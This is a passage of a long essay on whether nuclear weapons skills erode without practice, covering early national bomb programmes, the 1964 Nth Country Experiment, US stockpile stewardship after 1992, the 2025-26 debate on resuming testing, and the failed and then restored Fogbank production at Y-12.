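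Livermore looks like a better test of the argument, because it could draw on the American stock of nuclear material and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Only a small minority of those staff had designed weapons before, and relations with Los Alamos were often too tense for easy collaboration. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it did not have a successful one until 1955. The first explosion was so weak that it left the supporting tower standing. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures may only show that new designs are risky.

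The other countries all seem to have succeeded with their first tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their argument. If so much of the skill was local to Los Alamos, at least one country without it should have failed its first test. The record fits Dennis's milder view that lacking this skill slows a programme but is unlikely to stop it.

Later programmes suggest that buying modern equipment does not make up for a shortage of skilled people. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s and bought computers, software and specialized machinery from Western companies, yet had no weapon by 1991. Investigators called its shortage of skilled people its "Achilles heel". An Israeli air raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also set the programme back, so lack of skill was again only part of the explanation.

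### How much the evidence can bear

The timings are the weakest part of the case. Every country in the table had to produce its own fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the nuclear reaction) while it was designing the bomb, and this was usually a far larger job than the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been ready from the start. The countries also differed in urgency, money and industrial strength. We therefore cannot calculate how much tacit knowledge is worth from the fact that Britain took five years and the United States three, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not try to.

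The designers had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgment. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the 1987 report to Congress that described the gaps in the documentation was part of the campaign against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computing specialists did not claim their codes were enough, though they might have gained from saying so. This is a good answer to the charge of lobbying, but a weaker answer to concerns about their sample, which they built up through personal recommendations and which leaned towards senior people.

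A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons. Military demand for small, light and economical warheads had pushed designs "near the cliff", where a slight change could cause a failure. Everyone agreed that such designs needed experienced judgment. One designer said that much of the physics of larger and simpler weapons was "quite forgiving". MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a group content with a crude weapon would need much less skill.

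Later countries also knew that a bomb could be built, and a hiatus is unlikely to erase that knowledge. Before 1945, the Soviet government had not thought a bomb feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima it switched from a modest research effort to a crash programme. Many people in France believed that only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain's test in 1952 suggested otherwise. The knowledge also saved work. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they did not know which would succeed, but later countries could concentrate on one.

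The step from the atomic bomb to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb may show the same effect. Three of the four countries that followed the United States took less time over it than the Americans, who had needed seven years. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less once a country has its first weapon. But deep doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible had also delayed the early American work, and the later countries had no need to share those doubts.

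Engineers in civil nuclear power and conventional munitions also practise some of the skills needed to make nuclear weapons, so a country that gave up the weapons but kept those industries would keep some of those skills.

These objections are compatible with a moderate conclusion. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction. They expected that, after a long enough hiatus, even a country with detailed records would need considerable effort to rebuild its arsenal, perhaps enough for other countries to notice in time. They did not expect forgetting alone to prevent rearmament, and also wanted tight control of fissile material. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and governance.

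### Three newcomers design a bomb

The best evidence against the uninvention thesis came from Livermore, three decades before the article. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined them a year later. All three had earned their doctorates in 1964. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes them as typical of the physicists Livermore hired, with no training in the branches of physics that mattered most for weapons. The "Nth country" was whichever state might get the bomb next.

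To keep tacit knowledge out, the laboratory let the three communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. They submitted their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Almost half of that had gone into the final report and other documents, leaving little more than one and a half person-years for the design itself. According to the National Security Archive (2025), an experienced Livermore designer, James Frank, later told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They had chosen a harder type of weapon than they needed to, partly because they found it more interesting.

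This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the interviews. If designers need five years beside an expert to become useful, three beginners should not have been able to design a credible weapon from library sources in less than three years. The most likely explanation is that the two cases involve different tasks. The interviewees were talking about modern warheads close to the limits of performance, while the beginners needed only a weapon that would work and had few restrictions on its size. If so, a long hiatus would threaten a country's ability to design and maintain its most advanced weapons much more than its ability to make a basic one.

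The experiment also left out most of the work that had given the Soviet and British teams trouble. According to Dobson and colleagues, its rules excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, objects that designing a bomb on paper is nothing like making one. The three had specified their design in detail, apparently enough for a machine shop to work from. But Khariton's team also had a detailed description of a bomb, one that had already exploded, and still needed years of engineering.

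The newcomers had other advantages that a country restarting after a long gap might lack. Livermore's staff ran calculations and experiments for them on request, using only methods available in the open literature. The three also had two decades of published research to read, and they knew that a bomb could work. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank thought not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Experts also assessed their work. Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, but they did not know it would have worked until Livermore told them. If every experienced designer had died, a new team would have had to trust its own calculations or test the weapon.

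### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The laboratories had some experience of trusting calculations, because the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. They stayed open but relied more on computer codes, and some senior people left towards the end. Older designers described this period to MacKenzie and Spinardi, and one remembered that "you start[ed] to believe your calculations", and that young colleagues believed them even more once the old-timers had gone.

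When testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. The mistake came from a gap in scientific knowledge, and three years was too short for many people to forget how to do their jobs. But the laboratories had partly lost the habit of doubting their models, and they could not notice this until a test contradicted the models. During a longer pause, designers could therefore grow more confident while their judgment became less reliable.

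In 1993, after American nuclear testing had stopped again, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One predicted that the country would find "far too many people" willing to certify new or modified weapons on very little data. Another thought that if the laboratories could not test, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no dissent in the published record. They thought it quite plausible that nuclear weapons could be accidentally uninvented, remaining in service while the people who understood them from experience retired and died. Designers believed they now understood the ageing problem that had surprised them in 1961, but acknowledged that the weapons of that period had been more forgiving than the ones they would have to maintain without tests.

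## Weapons designers without nuclear tests, 1992 to 2026

On 23 September 1992, Los Alamos staff at the Nevada Test Site set off an underground nuclear explosion called Divider. It was the last American nuclear test, and the 1,054th according to *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021). Congress had just voted for a moratorium, and other experiments remained half-assembled at the site.

The moratorium still allowed up to fifteen more tests. President George H. W. Bush had accepted it reluctantly, because its sponsor had attached it to funding for a particle accelerator in Texas, a state Bush thought he needed to win that November. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary under his successor, Bill Clinton, worried that the fifteen tests would lead back to regular testing. In May 1993 she invited the directors of the weapons laboratories to Washington to argue for the tests against three physicists who wanted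 a ban.

Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who studied Livermore, interviewed ten people who were at the meeting, including O'Leary, and describes it in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* Their accounts differ, but all agree that it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one of the directors said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they had the same resources as before. The fifteen tests never took place.

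### How stockpile stewardship replaced testing

The government accepted the offer and set up stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain and certify nuclear weapons by simulation, experiment and inspection, without nuclear tests. Annual spending on the programme rose from about $4.5 billion at the start to more than $8 billion by 2015.

Under the old system, turning a designer's idea into a test could take several years. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara 2006) describes how, after the designers released a design, other staff ran preliminary experiments with ordinary explosives, chose a hole in Nevada, and built the device and its instruments. They then lowered everything into the hole on a rack, filled in the hole and detonated the device. A complicated test could involve hundreds of people and cost tens of millions of dollars, and no single person understood all of it. Novices joined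 a specialist group and took on more responsibility as they gained experience. Designers used the results to refine the weapon, and there was always another test to prepare.

Stewardship staff inspect existing warheads as they age, use experiments and simulations to estimate whether the changes they find matter, and repair or replace parts where necessary. In a life-extension programme, they refurbish a whole warhead type so it can stay in service for decades longer. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts) assess the weapons and advise the President on whether the country needs a nuclear test. The commander of US Strategic Command gives a separate opinion.

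George Miller, a weapons designer who later directed Livermore, argues in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the basis for confidence in the weapons has changed less than people think. He points out that the United States never tested enough weapons to measure their reliability statistically, and almost never tested one as the armed forces would have used it. A test gave a good idea of how much energy the weapon released but rarely showed why, because instruments could record very little from inside the device. Experts then and now have certified weapons by judgment, with test results as one part of the evidence.

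Martz (2014), writing at Los Alamos, took a less relaxed view and called testing the most important tool that designers had used for fifty years. Both views are defensible, because tests trained designers as well as supplying data. If certification always rested on judgment, losing the main way designers acquired that judgment is more serious than losing one source of data.

### The designers who retired

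After Divider, the Los Alamos workforce fell from about 15,600 to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. A commission on weapons expertise, set up by Congress and quoted by McNamara, found that the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers from 1993 to 1996, while more than 400 left.

John Richter, who retired in about 1997, was credited with 42 nuclear devices. China had built and tested 45 in its entire history, according to Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* (Wall Street Journal, about 2000). Richter had joined Los Alamos in 1958 and learned by following one or two designers around until he no longer needed them. He would try something, test it, and try something else if it failed. He thought he had sometimes learned more from the failures. One bomb design worked the first two times but failed the third and fourth because of hidden errors.

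Much of this experience was never written down. Donald McCoy, who directed the laboratory's computer simulation programme, told Fialka that designers under deadline pressure had made many changes without recording them, and that the drawings they worked from were out of date. Fialka estimated that about 50 Americans still had both the design knowledge and the test experience. Half of those at Los Alamos were in their mid-fifties and likely to retire within four years.

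Weapons designers also worried about the people who would replace them. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgment. Older designers had noticed the same overconfidence during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. A Los Alamos designer whom McNamara calls Robert said that weapons design had no equivalent of a bar exam, because everyone understood that tests sorted the good designers from the rest. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements?

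People whose standing depended on test experience raised these worries, so some scepticism is reasonable. But Miller was defending stewardship in 2025, so he had no such reason to dwell on the problem, and he still named overconfidence as the main risk for the laboratories.

### What the anthropologists found

Gusterson arrived in Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student and kept returning to interview its scientists, so he saw the laboratory both before and after testing ended. He concluded that tests were used to judge designers as well as weapons, since a designer gained standing by correctly predicting a result in front of colleagues. Within about a decade, Livermore went from insisting that it needed tests to saying that it could do without them, and its staff largely agreed. Gusterson thinks the laboratory found new forms of apprenticeship and new ways to decide whose judgment to trust,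 but he remained uneasy about how anyone could know that the new judgment was as good as the old.

Laura McNamara, also an anthropologist, went to Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there as a researcher and participant-observer. She interviewed people, sat in on classes for new designers and joined a training tour of the Nevada site. One engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her how to save a dying culture.

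McNamara found that the damage was uneven. Designers still had warheads to look after, but the physicists who had built instruments for underground tests had lost most of their work. By 2000 the average age in their division was 49, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. She spent an afternoon with a retired scientist who was annotating data from a 1980s test. He explained that many things could affect the quality of the data, and that someone without test experience might not know to allow for them.

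The laboratories tried to save this knowledge by archiving drawings, reports and computer inputs, recording experts on video, and setting up formal courses. Livermore began an information project in 1993, and Sandia filmed groups of veterans discussing particular weapons and indexed the recordings.

Both the archives and the courses ran into political trouble. In 1998 Sandia engineers were planning a flight test of a bomb-guidance system, partly to practise their design skills. Critics accused the laboratory of evading limits that Congress had placed on weapons design, and the project ended abruptly. A year later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a searchable archive of weapons knowledge would be an extraordinary target for spies, and the laboratories never built the archive it described. A government that wants to preserve a dangerous skill without using it will probably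 face the same two objections, that practice looks like a way to evade the ban and that good records attract spies.

McNamara doubted that archives could have preserved the designers' knowledge anyway. A memo written while preparing for a test made sense to the people doing that work. Years later it might help a historian or explain where some data came from, but its readers would no longer be doing the work that had given it meaning. She had more hope for the courses, because they brought newcomers together with veterans. One young designer, who worked every day with two respected senior colleagues, told her that there was "a lore to doing things" and that he was learning it.

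By 2006 McNamara judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced people had gone, but recruits were arriving and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal. She attributed the programmes' health to the laboratories' continuing mission and funding. Her evidence is good on whether the community survived, but weaker on whether its members could still design a working weapon, which an anthropologist cannot check. Sandia, where her paper appeared, also had an interest in the answer.

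Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, used interviews to answer the uninvention thesis more directly. MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated on designers, but Sims argued that weapons knowledge was spread over many specialties and had changed more than it had vanished. Inspecting old warheads, for example, had created skills that the laboratories needed much less when they replaced weapons regularly. Designers and engineers still knew their own jobs, but they had stopped working closely together because they had no new weapon to develop, and had lost the routines that connected their work.

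### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

According to Sims's interviews, designers and engineers relearned how to work together on the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a project that Congress funded with $25 million in 2006. It was meant to replace Cold War warheads with a design so conservative that the laboratories could certify it without a nuclear test. White made Los Alamos's case for the warhead in *The Reliable Replacement Warhead*, arguing that it could also allow a much smaller stockpile.

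The new warhead would have had a much larger margin against failure than Cold War designs, so its designers would have needed less of the fine judgment that Richter had gained by pushing designs until they failed.

The method for certifying it was already in use on older weapons. Designers estimate the margin, M, between how a part of the weapon should perform and the point at which the weapon would fail. They also estimate the uncertainty, U, in those figures. If M is much larger than U, say five times as large, they can be confident even when their simulations are somewhat wrong. If M only equals U, there is no room for error. Colleagues can also challenge written numbers more easily than they can challenge a senior designer's intuition.

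The method's weak point is U, which can include only sources of error that somebody has thought of. In 1961, for example, designers would have left out the ageing effect that surprised them. Choosing what belongs in U takes the same kind of judgment that the method is supposed to support.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who thought the country could do without tests, had proposed the simpler option of replacing old weapons with identical copies of tested designs, much as Russia later did. The laboratories instead chose to let refurbished weapons change over time under expert supervision. Kidder criticized this because every change made the country rely more on the experts. Copying avoids new design decisions, but it requires factories to reproduce old materials exactly, which also proved difficult.

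Congress later stopped funding the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and nobody built one. The teams had practised designing a warhead together, but not turning the design into a finished weapon.

### Who designs weapons in 2026

There seems to be no public count of designers with test experience more recent than Fialka's, but judging by age, few are probably left. A designer who finished a doctorate at 28 and needed five years to become useful would have been at least 33 at the time of Divider, and would be at least 67 in 2026. Some people with junior roles in the last tests may still be working at around sixty. Retired designers also come back to teach, as Richter did.

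Charles Nakhleh now runs the weapons programmes at Los Alamos, which employ about 6,000 people (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Leading the way for Weapons*, 2026). He joined in 1996, four years after the last test. When Fialka interviewed him, he was a 33-year-old student seeking out older designers for the bits of experience that "sort of live in the walls". His predecessor, who retired in March 2026 after more than forty years in the field, had started while testing was still routine.

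Nakhleh trained on a course called the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS, which senior designers set up in the late 1990s. As of 2000, it admitted about a dozen people every two years, all with doctorates. Richter lectured to them and was writing one of its textbooks. The students also had to work out why some of his last-minute changes had succeeded and write down the physics. Richter doubted that a computer code could ever contain all the secrets.

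TITANS still runs. The program lasts three years, and its 10 to 15 students spend up to twenty hours a week on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). A dozen people every two years is more than enough to replace the designers who retire. Recruitment has also recovered from the lows of the 1990s. The three laboratories had added thousands of staff by about 2023, when Ambrose, reporting for the American Institute of Physics, found their directors more concerned with keeping people than with hiring them.

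The magazine also describes a large effort to make old records usable. Los Alamos staff can now ask questions of an AI tool called Terrier, which searches more than two million classified documents. The tool's manager estimates that cataloguing eighty years of papers by hand would have taken one person about 2,000 years. Another team has filmed more than 100 experts, many close to retirement. The laboratory's staff also consult the detailed production records of Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado factory that made the plutonium cores of American weapons.

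These tools save time, but better access to explicit knowledge does not appear to have shortened a weapons designer's apprenticeship by much. New members of one warhead team get a package of essential reading and tests, which saves each of them an estimated 55 hours of searching, or about a week and a half of work. In the same issue of the laboratory magazine, the physicist Leslie Sherrill says that it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design. Designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi almost the same figures around 1990. Sherrill's estimate is a single remark rather than a measurement, so this evidence is only suggestive.

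### What the new warhead programmes exercise

By 2025 both supporters and critics of stewardship agreed that some skills had atrophied. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours a stronger nuclear arsenal, argued that life-extension programmes use only a few critical skills at a time and that others have atrophied. It wanted new or prototype warheads so that inexperienced designers could learn by pushing the limits of a design. Miller, who thinks stewardship has been a great success, compared the refurbished warheads produced so far to a restored 1980s Chevrolet and wrote that the skills for making major modifications had atrophied.

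Two current programmes go further than refurbishment. Livermore's W87-1, for the Air Force's next land-based missile, adapts a design from the testing era and needs newly made plutonium cores. Los Alamos is developing the W93 for submarine missiles, and the lab's magazine calls it the country's first new weapon in nearly thirty years. Designers and engineers have to work together to settle the requirements of a whole weapon, which few of them have done before. One W93 engineer came from the Navy and had no experience designing nuclear weapons. His team is recording its decisions and the reasons for them so that the next team can understand them.

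Neither programme will give its designers as much freedom as Richter had. Miller says the new designs differ in some details from tested ones but stay within a well-tested range. This is sensible if nobody can test them, but it means the designers get much more practice at being cautious than at inventing.

Weapons designers still carry out experiments that resemble parts of the old testing cycle. In subcritical experiments, conducted underground in Nevada, explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each experiment has a designer, a test director and a coordinator for the instruments, and hundreds of other people prepare the equipment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Miners, electricians and pipefitters maintain the tunnels. A new designer can therefore make a prediction and wait for the result, and colleagues can see whether the prediction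 was wrong.

Designers can wait years for an experimental result, which gives them few chances to learn from their mistakes. One Los Alamos experiment, in which explosives crush a mock weapon containing a substitute metal instead of plutonium, took eight years. In September 2025 the laboratory used its proton accelerator to film moving plutonium for the first time since 2007. By comparison, after Miller took over a failed design in 1974, his group designed, built and successfully tested a completely new one in about four months. He blames the slower pace on management and worn-out factories, and does not think a return to testing would fix it.

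### The call to resume testing

People were already arguing about this when President Trump intervened. In a September 2025 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Mark Schneider compared stewardship to putting aircraft into service without flying them. He thought the annual assessments had become partly political, and that a few tests would cost less than the experiments that had replaced them. In early October, a nominee for a senior post at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, said he knew of no plans for an above-ground nuclear explosion. He added that the annual assessment existed to identify any technical need for an underground test, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported.

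At the end of the month, Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Energy Department does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests, and others thought he meant missile tests. Statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

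*Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that the specialists interviewed expected other countries to test if the United States did, which would give those countries a chance to catch up. The United States has results from more than a thousand nuclear tests and some of the world's best computers for interpreting them. A rival with fewer results would probably learn more from each new test.

Miller answered Schneider the following month. Annual testing cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, and he expected the actual cost now to be much higher. The NNSA's entire budget for research, testing and engineering is about $3.28 billion, so tests would displace much of the work that now supports the assessments. He also thought that a few demonstration tests could do harm, because they would probably succeed and designers would become more confident without having learned much.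 Designers would learn humility only from a long programme of difficult designs, with room for failure, and he considered such a programme unnecessary. Miller helped to create stewardship, so he had a personal stake in it. But he has changed his mind at least once, since in 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for tighter limits on testing.

A year after Trump's statement, there was still no public sign of an American nuclear explosive test. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a large underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) linked the explosion to allegations that China was secretly conducting small nuclear tests. The following week, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear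 site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

Meanwhile, the government has been adding to its substitutes for testing. A company has begun building a fusion plant in Albuquerque that will expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by nuclear-news, says the plant is meant to check old weapons and new designs without a return to explosive tests. The administration has also dropped earlier limits on developing new warheads, so designers may get more practice even if the testing moratorium holds.

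### What anyone can know without a test

Nobody can directly show whether American designers have kept their skill. The people who assess the weapons are the designers whose judgment is in doubt, or colleagues with similar training. The assessments include critical reviews by a rival laboratory and by internal teams assigned to find faults. These reviews should catch individual mistakes, but they are less likely to catch an error that the whole profession shares.

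There is strong evidence that designers understand weapons better than they did in 1992. From the 1960s onwards, simulations seemed to show that energy was missing from nuclear tests, and scientists explained the discrepancy only after testing stopped. Designers once had to adjust their codes for almost every test, but Miller reports that one code can now match broad categories of past tests, often with little change. The three laboratories share El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore that was still the fastest in the world when AFCEA described it.

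However, matching old results is easier than predicting new ones, because everyone already knows the answers. The best public example of a real prediction comes from the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that compresses small capsules of fusion fuel. Its former director predicted that it would achieve ignition, releasing more energy than the laser delivered, by late 2012. It did not, and an Energy Department report that year said its shots were releasing less energy than the codes had predicted. Livermore achieved ignition in December 2022.

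The codes' predictions had been too optimistic and the people using them too confident, much as the older designers feared. But repeated experiments exposed the error, and the scientists learned enough to succeed ten years later. They have no equivalent experiment for a complete nuclear weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) argued that only experiments on whole systems can rule out unexpected interactions between parts. Subcritical experiments come closer to such a test than simulations do, but they stop before the chain reaction that everything else depends on.

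Even a nuclear test might not settle whether the skill has survived. If the United States took a warhead out of storage and it exploded as expected, that would mainly show that its designers in the 1970s and 1980s had done good work and that the weapon had aged well. A failure would be more informative, though a manufacturing fault might have caused it. To test the present designers, the country would have to explode a device they had designed themselves, preferably one that was difficult to design.

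The W93 comes closest, but its designers are keeping to familiar designs to avoid needing a nuclear test. If it enters service untested, that will show that a new generation can produce a design the country's own experts trust. An outside panel with access to the classified data could at least check whether that trust is reasonable. Miller recommends such a review and says the last one was in 1999.

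## Making warhead materials again after production stopped, 1989 to 2026

Weapons designers still had work after nuclear testing ended, but some factory workers who had made warhead materials did not, because the government had closed their plants. When the government wanted the materials again, it had to build or refit plants and train people who had never made the materials before. The best-known case is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a submarine missile warhead. Restarting production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, has been a larger and slower effort.

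### How Fogbank production stopped and restarted

Workers made Fogbank at Y-12, a weapons factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1975 until they finished the last W76s in 1989 (Jonathan Last, *The Fog of War*, Washington Examiner). In the early 1990s the government decided to end Fogbank production for good. It had no plans yet to refurbish the W76, so it dismantled the production plant and kept only a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests.

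In 2000 the NNSA started a life-extension program for the W76 and needed Fogbank again. The fullest public account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the GAO, the NNSA named Fogbank as one of the program's highest risks at the start. It knew that few records of the process survived from the 1980s, and that almost everyone with production experience had retired or left. In Last's version, by contrast, engineers opened the old warheads and found a substance they had no idea how to replicate.

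The NNSA planned to open a new plant early enough for two years of trial runs. Staff would practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and Los Alamos would develop a simpler substitute in case the trials failed.

The NNSA dropped the substitute material before any other part of the plan. It was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Los Alamos could not yet show with its computer models that another material would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank, which had worked in nuclear tests. Yet the NNSA had warned in its review of an earlier refurbishment against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again."

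Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 until 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads. The NNSA paid for more work there in 2004, which showed that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. But staff did less than they had planned and missed chances to learn more.

The new plant opened about a year late. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied. The NNSA chose the stricter ones late in the project, which meant adding earthquake-resistant equipment. The W76 programme manager complained when the opening date passed, but had no authority over the construction.

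| Step | Original plan | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New plant starts work | March 2005 | About a year later |
| Time for trial runs before the first warhead was due | At least two years | About half of that |
| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts putting refurbished warheads on submarines | April 2008 | April 2009 at the earliest |

In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for all its laboratories and factories, and it revived the search for a substitute. The emergency effort still missed the September deadline. Y-12 succeeded in the spring of 2008, nineteen years after production had stopped and eight years after the decision to restart it.

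### An impurity nobody knew about

Los Alamos explained the failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, and The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes the explanation. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and run it in a plant that met modern safety standards. The Fogbank they made was too pure to work properly because the original had depended on an impurity.

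In the 1980s, workers cleaned an ingredient with methods that left some of an impurity behind. Modern cleaning removed more of it. According to *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), engineers struggled for months to understand why their material was not good enough. After finding the cause, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it and monitored the amount.

The original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, and they never tested for it or controlled it, although a later step in the process relied on its effects. Interviewing all of them when the plant closed would not have revealed its role. A perfect archive would not have helped either, because it would have contained instructions to clean the ingredient, which their successors did anyway. Nobody had ever known what the impurity did, so this was not a loss of tacit knowledge. The closest parallel is the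 laser builders who copied a metal frame without knowing why it mattered, but they had a working example to copy, whereas by 2000 nobody was making Fogbank at full scale.

The failure could have happened even if production had never stopped. A supplier could have improved its cleaning in 1995 and spoiled the next batch. But the workers would then have had good batches from the month before to compare it with, and only one recent change to investigate. After the gap, the building, equipment, cleaning methods and crew were all new, and any of them might have been the cause.

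The engineers had some of the original Fogbank to compare with their own. Without it, they might have known that their material failed but not how it differed from the original. Keeping samples of ingredients and finished products is cheap and, unlike an interview, can preserve details nobody thought to mention.

The restart also left Y-12 with a better understanding of the process than it had in the 1980s. The amount of the impurity used to be accidental and is now set by a written specification. However, relearning the process caused the NNSA to miss a deadline.

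### Lost knowledge or bad management

The GAO put the cost of the Fogbank problems at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went on fixing production, while $23 million went on the substitute and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby for a year. The NNSA spent part of the Pantex money on maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

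A higher figure of $92 million, which was circulating in April 2026, probably comes from counting the $23 million for the alternative material twice. Last wrote that the NNSA had invested $23 million in an alternative and then spent "an additional $69 million" on Fogbank, but the $69 million already includes the $23 million.

Even the correct total for the Fogbank overrun, $69 million, is small for a weapons programme. It is roughly 2% of the NNSA's 2009 estimate for the whole W76 refurbishment, which was about $3.1 billion. But it excludes the cost of the new plant, which the country needed only because it had dismantled the old one.

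In a list of questions and answers published in August 2009, the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for FOGBANK. It said it had faced the problems anyone should expect when starting to make a complex material from scratch, but admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the list in full.

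The NNSA's denial is hard to reconcile with the GAO's finding that few records survived, but the two agencies partly disagreed about what counts as a recipe. The NNSA still had a recipe in the sense that its staff could reconstruct a process from the surviving records. But when they followed that process with modern ingredients, the Fogbank they made was unusable. The NNSA also had a reason to play down the loss, since members of Congress were questioning whether it could maintain old warheads at all.

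Others thought the NNSA had managed the work badly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) argued that the GAO's findings showed poor planning and incompetent management. It was replying to a *Los Angeles Times* article that had presented the delay as evidence that expertise was eroding as Cold War scientists retired. The GAO itself concluded that the NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had carried out its own plan, and noted that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly.

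The dates support this more strongly than the critics noticed. The NNSA had originally allowed two years of trial runs to relearn the process. The plant opened around spring 2006 and was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, so relearning took about as long as planned. If the plant had opened on time, the NNSA might have met or nearly met its deadline, even with the impurity problem. But the laboratories and outside companies joined the emergency effort, and an ordinary effort might have taken longer.

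So lost knowledge probably explains why Y-12 needed two years of trials, and bad management explains why the trials finished late. But some of the bad management also came from lost experience. The GAO thought problems with the new plant had been more likely because Y-12 lacked recent experience in managing construction and applying safety rules, which is much the same skill that reactor builders lost.

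Two other refurbishments in the GAO report show how easily a management problem can be mistaken for lost skill, or can hide it. Work on the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles, ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. The GAO mainly blamed weak management and unclear leadership, but also the difficulty of restarting an "atrophied production complex" and training technicians. On the B61 bomb, the NNSA wanted to reuse a plastic that it no longer made. Tests showed the plastic failed under certain conditions, so the NNSA spent $11 million trying to make a better one, without success. Those conditions came from requirements written in the 1960s, and it later turned out that the armed forces no longer used the bomb in them. The NNSA went back to the old plastic and took what it needed from dismantled bombs.

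Fogbank also figured in the debate over new weapons. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* recalls that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, since it suggested that the country could not keep remaking old materials. The group, which campaigns for disarmament, drew the opposite conclusion from the Los Alamos article and thought Fogbank had only needed some priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suspected that Senator Jon Kyl would also use the episode to argue for the new weapons and factories he wanted, though it thought his proposals did not stem from Fogbank alone.

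This may be why people kept blaming Fogbank after the NNSA had fixed it. In June 2009 Peter Stockton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, insisted that Fogbank was still holding up deliveries to the Navy. The NNSA denied this, and the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis was very sceptical of the claim in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*.

### Plutonium pits

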